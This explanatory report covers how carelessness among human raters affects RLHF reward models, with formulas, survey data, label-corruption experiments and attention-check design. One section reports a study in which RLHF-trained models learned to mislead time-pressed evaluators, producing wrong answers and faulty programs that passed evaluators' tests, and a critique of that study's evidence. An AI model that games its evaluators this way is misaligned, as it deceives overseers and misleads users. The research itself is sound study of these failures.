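# Weighting Human Feedback by Evidence of Rater Attentiveness

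## What does it mean for a rater to be attentive, and where does this enter AI training?

Companies train chatbots partly on human judgments of which of two answers is better. The people who make these judgments, called raters, include paid annotators or crowdworkers and ordinary users who click on the answer they like. The companies then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones raters chose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

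Some raters choose without reading. Weighting feedback by attentiveness means looking for evidence of this, such as a very fast answer or a failed trap question, and giving suspect judgments less influence over the model, or none. Survey researchers have long screened questionnaires in a similar way. But human judgments look noisy for many reasons besides raters not reading.

### From a click to a trained model

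PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored answers from many language models, contains the question "Do you know who the South African president is?" The model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that, as of its last update, the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the field, uses this pair as its running example. The preference alone doesn't show whether the rater was attentive. A rater who read both answers and knew that Ramaphosa replaced Zuma in 2018 would pick GPT-4's, but so would a rater who read neither and clicked on the longer one.

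The rater's page typically shows the prompt and the two answers side by side, but how much else it includes varies. ChatGPT's comparison mode occasionally shows a user two answers and asks for a single click. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI assistants handle personal information, had raters tick boxes for anything each answer leaked or left out, choose one answer, and explain the choice in at least 12 words. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version without a tie.

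Little of this detail reaches the model. Lambert notes that developers who collected eight-point answers still reduced them to a binary signal for training. The resulting preference label contains a prompt, two responses, and one digit for which response won. It doesn't show how long the rater spent on the page. One careless ranking can also produce many labels. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documentation of six model families, reports that raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked four to nine answers at once, and that OpenAI trained on every pair in each ranking except ties. A ranking of nine answers yields up to 36 such pairs.

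The next step turns labels into scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training adjusts the model to make the observed choices as likely as possible, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too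 far from the model it started as, because it could otherwise find answers that exploit the reward model's flaws.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the chatbot itself to the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry likelihood but scores an answer by how much more probable the chatbot makes it than the starting model did.

The standard formula for both methods weights every label equally and has no term for the rater. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) remark in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that engineering teams usually treat the annotated data as a gold standard.

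### A number for attention

Attentiveness is the degree to which a label depends on the content on the page. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give it a number, η (eta), between 0 and 1:

P(label = A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

Here p is the chance that a fully attentive rater picks A. Suppose p = 0.8. At η = 1 the rater is fully attentive and picks A with probability 0.80. At η = 0.6 the probability is 0.68, and at η = 0 it is 0.50, whatever the two answers contain.

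We can picture the rater in the middle case as having two modes. On 60% of items, the rater reads and judges, which contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the chance of picking A. On the other 40%, the rater clicks at random, which contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The sum is again 0.68. Liu, Cai and colleagues use this same model, in which the employer would like to raise the probability that the rater is in the reading mode.

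This kind of random labeling shrinks the gap between a reward model's scores for a good answer and a bad one, but does not put the bad one ahead. Given plenty of labels on the pair above, Bradley–Terry training would put the gap at 1.39 if η = 1, 0.75 if η = 0.6, and zero if η = 0.

Liu and colleagues offer a second version, in which low commitment multiplies the score gap by a number below 1 before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. On close calls the two versions nearly agree. For p = 0.8 and a commitment of 0.6, the second gives 0.70 and the two-mode version gives 0.68. They differ more on easy items. If 99% of careful readers would pick A, then at the same commitment the two-mode rater picks it 79% of the time and the second rater 94% of the time. The two-mode version describes a rater who sometimes does not look at all, while the second fits one who skims but still gets the obvious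 cases right. A test that relies on obvious cases is therefore much more likely to catch the two-mode rater.

### Other reasons for a noisy label

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored an identical answer to an identical prompt more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They found 44. In one of them, the model had only repeated the prompt, and the rater gave this a 1 on one occasion and a 47 on another. The 1 is a sensible score for a useless answer, but the 47 looks inattentive, as if the rater had not read the answer, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

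Raters who have no opinion can also give inconsistent scores, but for a different reason. One rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Closer reading would not have helped, because the exchange contains hardly anything to have a view about. Scores can also vary because a rater has only a weak preference. A neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" got 87 and then 54 from the same person. The reply can seem balanced or evasive, depending on which thought comes first. If a rater like this chooses between two such replies many times and splits 60–40, the split accurately reflects that rater's preference, and a developer has good reason to train on it.

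A rater can pay full attention and still have low skill. On the South African question, for example, a rater who reads both answers carefully but wrongly believes that Zuma is still president picks the wrong one.

Raters can also disagree honestly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and that each can apply their own meaning consistently throughout the task. They would attribute that disagreement to the wording of the question, and reserve the term "preference heterogeneity" for people who understand the question the same way but want different things. Some projects deliberately look for such differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India were instructed to label by their own opinion rather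 than a rubric. Treating their disagreements as error would discard the differences the project set out to collect.

In the formula, η covers only inattention, and p covers the other cases. A rater with no opinion has p = 1/2, so η makes no difference to the label. A rater with a weak preference has a p close to 1/2. A rater who has low skill or honestly disagrees has a p that differs from other people's.

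The data record only a rater's clicks, not p or η, and a single click on A is compatible with every case above. More clicks of the same kind don't help, because p and η enter the formula only through the product η(p − 1/2). In Cai and Li's example, a rater who reads everything and mildly prefers A (p = 0.6, η = 1) picks A 60% of the time, as does a rater who overwhelmingly prefers A but mostly does not look (p = 1, η = 0.2). Telling them apart requires information from outside the labels, such as a known answer, a repeated item, a timing record or a prior assumption about p, which Cai and Li use to estimate η.

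Cai and Li define p as the share of the whole population that would prefer A, so an attentive rater who disagrees with the majority can get a low η. For example, a rater might read every word and consistently prefer B on items where 80% of people prefer A. Because η must lie between 0 and 1, the formula can only give this rater a 50% to 80% chance of picking A. The closest fit is η = 0, the same score as a rater who picks at random.

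Ghafouri and colleagues think inattention accounts for a minor part of the observed noise. They report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and the type of content. They attribute 25 of their 44 cases to having no opinion, 14 to preferences that the raters constructed on the spot, four to failures of measurement such as the unread echo, and one to a real but unsettled view. Their argument about wording and content is stronger than this tally, which is weak evidence because the classification relied on what the item was about. They classified every inconsistency on generic content, including greetings, as a lack of opinion, so they would have put a rater who wasn't looking when "Hello" came up in the same category.

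### Careless but not random

A rater who does not read the answers chooses at random at best. People in a hurry may well follow a rule instead, such as picking the longer answer or always clicking on the left. Survey researchers call it satisficing when respondents settle for the first answer that will do, and Ghafouri and colleagues list sensitivity to presentation order as a sign of it. Lambert lists wordiness, formatting and a strong opening among the features that sway preference data. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of how language researchers treat disagreement between annotators, pairwise comparison tends to favour assertive or rhetorically striking responses.

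The attentiveness formula does not cover any of this. To include it, replace the coin with a rule that picks A with probability s:

P(label = A) = ηp + (1 − η)s

When s = 1/2, this reduces to the old formula. Suppose that A is the better answer but the shorter one, and that inattentive raters choose the longer answer nine times in ten, so s = 0.1. With p = 0.8 and η = 0.5, the chance of picking A is 0.45. It would be 0.65 if inattentive raters clicked at random. The shortcut makes raters pick the worse answer more often than the better one, and a reward model trained on many such pairs will learn to favor longer answers.

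Shuffling the answers counters one of these rules, always choosing the same side. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compared AI-written answers with real ones from discussion platforms, showed the two answers for each item in random order in its human evaluation to reduce position bias. A rater who always clicks left then picks each answer half the time, as if choosing at random. Shuffling doesn't counter a rule of choosing the longer answer, because that answer is longer on either side of the screen. A preference for long answers also doesn't prove carelessness, since attentive raters may share it, sometimes with good reason.

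### What developers can do, and what they publish

One response to inattention is to pay annotators to be careful. In the scheme that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyse, an annotator earns a base wage, plus a bonus if their work on gold questions passes a statistical test. Gold questions look like ordinary items, but the developer treats their answers as known. This option exists only for paid annotators. Chatbot users earn nothing for comparing answers, and, as Cai and Li observe, the platform cannot insert gold questions because users write their own prompts.

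The other responses are applied after the labels are collected. Developers can remove raters who seem inattentive, as Cai and Li do with users whose estimated η is low. They can keep every label but give doubtful ones less weight in the training loss. Or they can model carelessness in the likelihood, for instance by replacing σ(gap) with 1/2 + η(σ(gap) − 1/2), so that the reward model is not fitted to random answers as if they were preferences.

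Little is known about which of these the large developers use. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about acquiring training data. The average was 31%. Google got 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8%, and xAI and Mistral zero. Those scores also cover web crawling and licensed data. Three of the twelve indicators concern data that people produce for the developer, and none concerns how a company checks that its raters are reading.

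Most public information about raters comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023. Chalkidis's audit found that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reported the number of labelers (40), their demographics, and a screening process based largely on agreement with the researchers' own labels. The audit found no further information on hiring or screening for GPT-4 and its successors. Anthropic's 2022 paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant says plainly that the company chose the most prolific crowdworkers and did not filter them by agreement "or other direct measures of label quality". According to Chalkidis, Anthropic's later documents state that outside platforms engage and manage the workers.

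## How common is careless feedback, and how much harm does it do?

Developers publish little about their raters, so estimates of carelessness come mostly from survey research and crowdwork (small paid tasks done online). Published rates range from 3% to 46% of participants, according to *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026), and 8–12% is typical of research samples. *The effectiveness of warning statements in reducing careless responding* (Brühlmann, Memeti and colleagues, 2024) attributes the spread to differences in who takes part and how researchers detect carelessness.

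### Rates in surveys and crowdwork

The measured rate of careless responding depends heavily on the test. Ertuna and colleagues had 1,112 Turkish university students fill in a paper questionnaire in class. One item told them to tick "Neutral", and 126 students (11.3%) ticked something else. A student ticking one of the five boxes at random would pass one time in five, so the number of random tickers could be nearer 158, or 14%. A student who ticked the middle box every time would always pass. But some of the 126 may have been conscientious students who slipped once.

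In *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021) recruited 564 of the best-rated workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a crowdwork marketplace, and paid them over $22 an hour. Of these, 126 (22.3%) failed at least one of three attention checks. But 94 of the 126 failed an "honesty check", which required them to answer "strongly agree" to two statements, including "I applied sufficient attention while completing this study", so even answering "agree" counted as a failure. Only 31 people failed the logic check, which asked questions such as whether they would rather eat fruit than paper, and 27 failed the time check by finishing in under 70% of the expected time. Six people failed all three checks, so without the honesty check at most 52 people (9%) would have failed.

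Ordinary MTurk workers did far worse in a 2024 pilot by Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), reported in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*. About 80–85% of them got at least one of five trivial questions wrong, and requiring a 95% approval rating made no real difference. One question asked whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad, and the only accepted answer was the lowest of seven levels of agreement. This marking is strict, but it can't explain much of the gap because workers with MTurk's "Master" status almost never failed. In *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, respondents failed on average about 24% of attention checks on MTurk and 7% on Prolific, a rival platform.

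More recently, raters have been able to avoid reading by having a chatbot do it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in mid-2025 and looked for answers written with a language model. The share of participants they flagged ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. They relied largely on records of copying and pasting, had no ground truth, and could not distinguish participants who let the chatbot answer from those who used it to correct their grammar. If a rater comparing two responses pastes both into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends, the label does depend on the content and the rater will pass most checks, but the label records the chatbot's preference instead of the rater's.

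All of these people were filling in questionnaires, but Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested people who were judging AI output. They hired Prolific workers with perfect approval records and included pairs where one response belonged to a different prompt. The workers scored the misplaced response lower over 97% of the time. Someone scoring at random would do so at most half the time, so random scoring can account for at most about 6% of these judgments. But the test is easy enough that a rater who skims would pass it.

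### Disagreement is not an error rate

The noise figures quoted for preference datasets are higher, but they mostly measure disagreement. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites four earlier works for the claim that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) quotes agreement of 76% for judgments of summaries and 73% between annotators on general instructions. The remaining quarter or so are disagreements, which are not necessarily errors.

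The attentiveness formula shows why this is wrong. Suppose that on every pair a share p of attentive raters would pick A, and that every rater has attentiveness η. Two raters then agree with probability

1/2 + 2η²(p − 1/2)²

Two explanations fit an agreement rate of 73% equally well. If η = 1 and p = 0.84, everyone reads every item and about one person in six has a minority preference. If η = 0.68 and p = 1, everyone would agree if they read the items, but they don't read about a third of them. A developer should keep every label in the first case and look for careless raters in the second.

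Agreement is lower still on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) quotes 63% agreement between researchers and annotators, and participants in Wu's own study matched the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu infers baseline noise of 10–15% from the 63% figure. That looks too low if noise means independent errors, since two people who each err on 12.5% of pairs would agree 78% of the time.

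There is no good estimate of how often ordinary users give careless feedback. According to *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), which examines a website where visitors vote between chatbots, nobody can estimate the share of apathetic votes because a random vote looks just like a considered but unusual one. In the paper's experiment, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of the three chatbots it tracked by five places on the leaderboard.

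### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Wu's human experiment is based on a psychology study in which experimenters asked people to choose between two faces, secretly handed them the one they hadn't chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness".

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from HH-RLHF. After choosing, participants sometimes had to justify their choice on a new page, which showed one response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps (91%). Eleven people objected at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

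One participant chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. The justification page then showed the rival answer instead, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that answer's "specific and accurate information".

The 91% is not a rate of careless labeling. Every participant had already made a choice before the swap, and the experiment can't tell us how carefully. The written justifications are more informative on this point. Wu had language models sort them, then checked the results by hand:

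| What the justification drew on | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| An explicit objection to the swap | 9% |
| The response originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected response now on screen | 21% |
| Nothing specific ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |

The 34.5% could still describe the response they chose, so they must have read it, but they probably paid little attention to the justification page. The 21% read that page but had lost track of their own choice. It seems that only the last group may have read nothing, and some of them may just dislike writing. The justifications on missed swaps were also no shorter than genuine ones, and were written no faster. A written reason is therefore weaker evidence of a considered choice than a developer might hope.

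### What happens when researchers corrupt the labels

Wu's other main experiment measured the harm directly. Wu trained two reward models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), on 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs after flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the chosen one. Wu then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with unflipped labels. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the model gives the chosen response the higher score. The reward margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged over the pairs.

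Flipping labels barely changed accuracy at first, but the margin halved once an estimated 16.3% of labels were flipped for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger.

We have to convert these numbers before applying them to careless raters, because a flipped label is worse than a random one. A random click matches the original label half the time, so random clicking on a share x of the labels flips only x/2 of them. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore weakens the signal as much as random clicking on 20%. In the attentiveness formula, a flip rate of f corresponds to η = 1 − 2f. Wu's two halving points become 33% and 65% random clicking, which is high by the standards of most surveys. The accuracy figures below are for the smaller model.

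| Labels flipped | Equivalent share of random clicks | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Correlation between score and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 20% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 60% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 100% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Careless feedback shrinks the margin before it lowers accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which response is ahead. In the earlier example, 80% of careful raters prefer A and the gap is 1.39. Flipping 22% of the labels would halve the gap to 0.69, but A would still win.

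A smaller margin may not matter in itself. Halving every gap changes no ranking, and a developer can compensate in the next stage by relaxing the penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. Shen and colleagues found that noise made reward models better calibrated. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on the original labels had been overconfident.

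Wu also found changes in ranking, which are more worrying. With only 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs the opposite way from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point because these changes corrected nearly as many rankings as they made wrong.

The corrupted models' scores also tracked length more closely. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the share of flipped labels went from 0% to 30%. At 50%, the labels contain no information, and the scores bunch together so tightly that the ordinary correlation drops. But the rank correlation, which depends only on order, reached 0.39, so the model still tended to score longer responses higher. Length is easy for a network to learn, so it can affect the scores even when the labels carry little information about quality. At exactly 50%, the labels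 favor neither long nor short responses except by chance, so the preference presumably comes from the network itself.

Wu then used Best-of-N selection to check whether this would affect what users see. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a corrupted reward model selected the one it scored highest among N of them, and the reward model trained on the original labels graded that response. Selection with the uncorrupted model raised the grade by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased, and at 50% corruption, selection was effectively no better than picking at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with N, because under any scoring rule the top score among 64 candidates will on average exceed the top score among two. A developer who looked only at those scores would think the selection was working. One weakness of the test is that the grader is itself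 a reward model trained on HH-RLHF, so the grades measure agreement with that model, not with people.

### How much noise reward models tolerate

Other experiments support the view that moderate random noise does limited harm. Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four public datasets and concluded that performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong. With 30% flipped, most of their models kept over 90% of their peak accuracy. The worst case, a seven-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, kept 79%. That could be a serious loss, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and a model that peaked at 70% would have fallen to about 55%.

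Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, came closer to imitating inattention. They took labels on a seven-level scale and replaced some of them with random draws, to represent fatigue, misunderstanding or lack of attention. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test:

| Labels replaced at random | Average score | Difficult chat questions | Safety questions |
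|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.728 | 0.897 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.678 | 0.885 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.636 | 0.878 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.548 | 0.743 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.441 | 0.480 |

When half the labels were random, the model lost about nine points on difficult chat questions but only two on safety. On a second benchmark, randomizing 25% of the labels had no measurable effect. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted every label one level up or down, as a rater with slightly unusual standards might, the RewardBench average did not change.

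If a tenth of raters click at random, and their clicks are spread evenly across the data, a developer can expect a slightly weaker reward model. Collecting more labels will make up much of the loss, but halving η roughly quadruples the number needed to establish which of two close responses people prefer.

In practice, errors from inattention may be more common on some comparisons than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a model in which the chance that a preference label is flipped depends on the content and on how the two responses relate. This is consistent with a rater who skims, judges the obvious cases correctly and guesses at the rest.

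Wu tested an extreme version of this by flipping 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while flipping those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. After the narrow-margin flips, the smaller model ranked 40% of test pairs the opposite way from the uncorrupted one, compared with 23% after the wide-margin flips. Wu suggests that close pairs drive most of the learning. The Bradley–Terry loss supports this, because a correctly labeled pair pushes the scores apart with strength 1 − σ(gap). That is 0.5 for a tie but only 0.12 for a gap of 2, so once a model has the easy pairs right, it learns mainly from the close ones. But this explanation is incomplete, because a flipped pair with a gap of 2 pushes the scores in the wrong direction with strength 0.88.

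The experiment also corrupts the labels more than carelessness would. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, whereas a rater who guesses on those pairs gets half right, which makes the labels uninformative rather than misleading.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preference damaged the reward model, and that flipping labels identified as incorrect improved it. This seems to contradict Wu's result, but both can hold if many of the labels on these pairs were wrong, while most of Wu's close pairs were labeled correctly. A developer who sees only a low margin can't tell which situation applies, or whether the rater was careless in either.

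### When training exploits raters' shortcuts

The tolerance for noise disappears if careless raters make the same mistake. Ertuna and colleagues found that careless students differed systematically from attentive ones, in a way that suggests they tended to agree with whatever the item said. The equivalent in preference data would be a shared habit of picking the longer or more confident response. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias, and the chatbot would learn to write longer, more confident responses.

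Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a computer program, and paid more for correct verdicts. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their output more often. Evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers about the passages before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

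In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The trained model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and passed all the tests evaluators devised.

These evaluators were not careless. They used their full three minutes on the passages and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's (558 seconds against 540). But the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), which takes over 15 minutes to read at 200 words a minute. Wen's result is about people without enough time, so removing inattentive raters would not have changed it.

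Later work casts doubt on the explanation of how the models became misleading. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. Because it had little chance to learn to answer correctly, it learned to sound correct instead. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation vanished. It also vanished when they used the newer model with shortened passages, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. They still think that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.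 Wen's experiment remains good evidence that rushed people approve wrong answers from a model trained this way, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training produces such models.

Hosking and colleagues had already found that, even without a three-minute limit, raters are swayed by how confident a response sounds. They instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked the errors that crowdworkers marked against their own careful annotations of 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the response was assertive. Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, although better responses may also sound more assertive. Raters can notice a confident tone just by reading, but they have to look up a fact to check it. Nearly all of these workers had spotted the misplaced responses,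 so screening them for attention would have barely reduced the bias.

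## Do attention checks and gold questions find careless raters?

The usual way to look for careless raters is to plant items with a known correct response among the real ones. A wrong response counts as evidence that the rater was not reading.

### The main types

An instructed response item tells people which option to pick. Brühlmann and colleagues placed three among 300 personality statements, including "Please select 'Moderately Inaccurate' for this item". An instructional manipulation check, which Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko introduced in 2009, hides the instruction in the text that leads up to a question. *Can we trust online crowdworkers?* (Jonell, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an instruction to ignore a question and click "other". People who skip the instruction answer the question and fail the check.

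A bogus item is a statement that is true of almost nobody, such as "I eat cement occasionally", which Brühlmann and colleagues used. Agreeing with it counts as a failure.

Honesty questions only work if careless people admit that they did not pay attention. *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life* (2026) asked online participants whether their data should be included in the analysis. Nobody said no, although 69 of the 509 recruits had failed to copy a single highlighted word correctly.

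In one gold question from Liu and colleagues, a user asks how to make a former partner feel bad through social media. One response advises against it, and the other suggests posting hurtful comments. The rater has to pick the safer response.

Gold questions are a more realistic test than instructed items because they require raters to do the actual job, whereas a rater can pass an instructed item without comparing any responses. But a rater can also fail a gold question through low skill or honest disagreement.

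### What a failed check means

People who fail an instructed item tend to be careless in other ways. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber report in *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* (2021) that those who failed were also more likely to rush, skip questions, contradict themselves and give the same answer down a whole column. In the classroom survey by Ertuna and colleagues, two other measures, runs of identical answers and consistency between related items, identified the same group of students.

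A single failed check is weak evidence that a rater is generally careless. Gummer and colleagues found that inattentiveness depends partly on the setting, so someone who fails a check in one setting may read carefully in another.

Some people also fail on purpose. Silber estimates in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* that 61% of those who failed an instructed item did so deliberately. Some respondents found such items controlling or annoying. A person who refuses an instruction has read it, so these failures are false alarms if the aim is to measure attention. More people complied when the item gave a reason they could understand. Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) show such an item in *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*. It explains that the answer will prove that an attentive person, not a computer program, is filling in the survey.

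Others read the item and still give an unexpected answer. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* cites a study by Curran and Hauser in which some people failed such items even after reading them aloud.

Different checks also catch different people. In the study by Saravanos and colleagues, passing the logic check correlated with passing the honesty check at only 0.31, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The time check correlated with the other two at 0.13 and 0.14. If all three measured the same attentiveness well, these correlations would be much higher. Participants who had used the kind of technology described in the survey were also more likely to pass the logic and honesty checks. They may have found the survey more interesting, or the checks may partly measure familiarity with the subject.

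Jonell and colleagues' own experiment is closer to preference labeling. They showed 72 people pairs of videos of an animated character talking and asked which character moved in a more human-like way, with "no difference" as an option. On four of the 21 pairs, a caption or a synthetic voice told participants to report the video as broken, and 69 people passed all four checks. Two other pairs showed the same recording twice, and 32 people failed at least once to answer "no difference."

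A developer who relied on the spoken and written instructions would conclude that nearly all the raters were attentive, but one who relied on the identical pairs would suspect almost half of them. The instructions were probably too easy, because even a distracted viewer will notice them when they interrupt the task. The identical pairs may be unfair, because someone who watches closely and expects a difference may well imagine one. Failure rates were similar online and in a laboratory with a researcher in the room, which suggests that distraction at home was not the main cause, though each group had only 24 people.

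### How many mistakes to allow

One two-option gold question is a weak test, because someone who clicks at random passes half the time. Suppose a developer asks five of these questions and excludes anyone who misses one. A random clicker passes with probability (1/2)^5, or 3.1%. But a careful rater who gets each question right 95% of the time is excluded with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%.

Asking ten questions and allowing two mistakes works much better. The random clicker passes 5.5% of the time, and the careful rater fails only about 1% of the time. The difference matters because most raters are careful. Here is what each rule would do to 1,000 raters if 100 of them clicked at random:

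| Rule | Random clickers excluded (of 100) | Careful raters excluded (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes in five questions | 97 | 204 |
| At most two mistakes in ten questions | 95 | 10 |

Under the strict rule, two out of three excluded raters were careful.

The choice of rule matters just as much in real surveys. In Brühlmann and colleagues' study, 45% of participants who received no warning failed at least one of six checks, but only 9% failed three or more. In *The Acquiescence Trap*, CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, recommends spreading several checks through a survey and allowing some errors.

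The lenient rule often misses people who read only some of the time. Suppose a rater with η = 0.6 reads 60% of the items, gets 95% of those right and guesses on the other 40%. This rater answers 77% of gold questions correctly and passes the ten-question test 59% of the time. Developers need far more than ten questions to find such raters.

These figures also assume that a careful rater's mistakes are independent of each other. If the answer key is wrong on one question, every careful rater loses a mark on it, which raises the false-alarm rate for all of them.

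### Letting a reward model choose the questions

Liu and colleagues propose an easy way to find gold questions for preference data. An existing reward model estimates the probability P̂ that people would prefer one response to the other. The developer ranks the items by certainty, |P̂ − 1/2|, and uses the top ones as gold questions, ideally after experts have removed any doubtful ones. This avoids pairs like two similar essays on the history of the bed, where a thoughtful choice can't be distinguished from a coin flip. The items also resemble the rest of the work because they come from the same dataset.

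On most of the six datasets Liu and colleagues tried, the reward model's most confident predictions matched the existing labels more than 90% of the time. Some answers in the key could still be wrong, so the expert review is important.

They then compared these gold questions with instructed items, using 90 raters on Prolific. Each rater judged nine pairs for safety, including two checks, and earned £1 plus a 50p bonus for passing both. Half the raters saw ordinary gold questions. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that announced an attention check and told them which response to select. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy on the seven remaining pairs:

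| Type of check | Accuracy of raters who passed both | Accuracy of raters who failed at least one | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold question | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| Instructed item | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

Liu and colleagues plausibly conclude that gold questions are better at telling good raters from bad ones, but their experiment is too small to establish this. With only seven pairs per rater, a single mistake changes a rater's accuracy by 14 points. The two gaps differ by 4.1 points, and if a third of the raters in each half failed a check, chance alone would give that difference a standard error of five or six points.

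In the printed version of the instructed item about the former partner, the added sentence is an instruction to select the response that recommends hurtful comments, although the raters' task was to pick the safer response. A rater who read both responses and correctly picked the safer one, but overlooked the added sentence, would fail the check.

More seriously, reward models also helped to choose the seven pairs used to measure accuracy. Liu and colleagues kept only pairs where a reward model gave the existing label a probability above 90%. So the experiment shows that raters who agree with a reward model on two pairs tend to agree with a reward model on seven other pairs. That could be because they are attentive, or because they share the outlook of the people whose labels trained the models.

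A developer who screens raters with this method would record some disagreement with the reward model as carelessness. Suppose a rater reads everything but disagrees with the model on 20% of its confident choices. This rater has a 32% chance of failing the ten-question test, against about 1% for a rater who disagrees on 5%. If the old model had learned to overrate long or confident responses, raters who did not share that bias would fail more often, and the developer would train the next model on the choices of those who remained. Some groups of raters may also disagree with the model more than others.

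Choosing only extremely one-sided questions reduces this problem, because hardly anyone will sincerely think the hurtful advice is safer. But people who skim will also pass such easy questions. Harder questions would catch them, but would also catch more people who honestly disagree.

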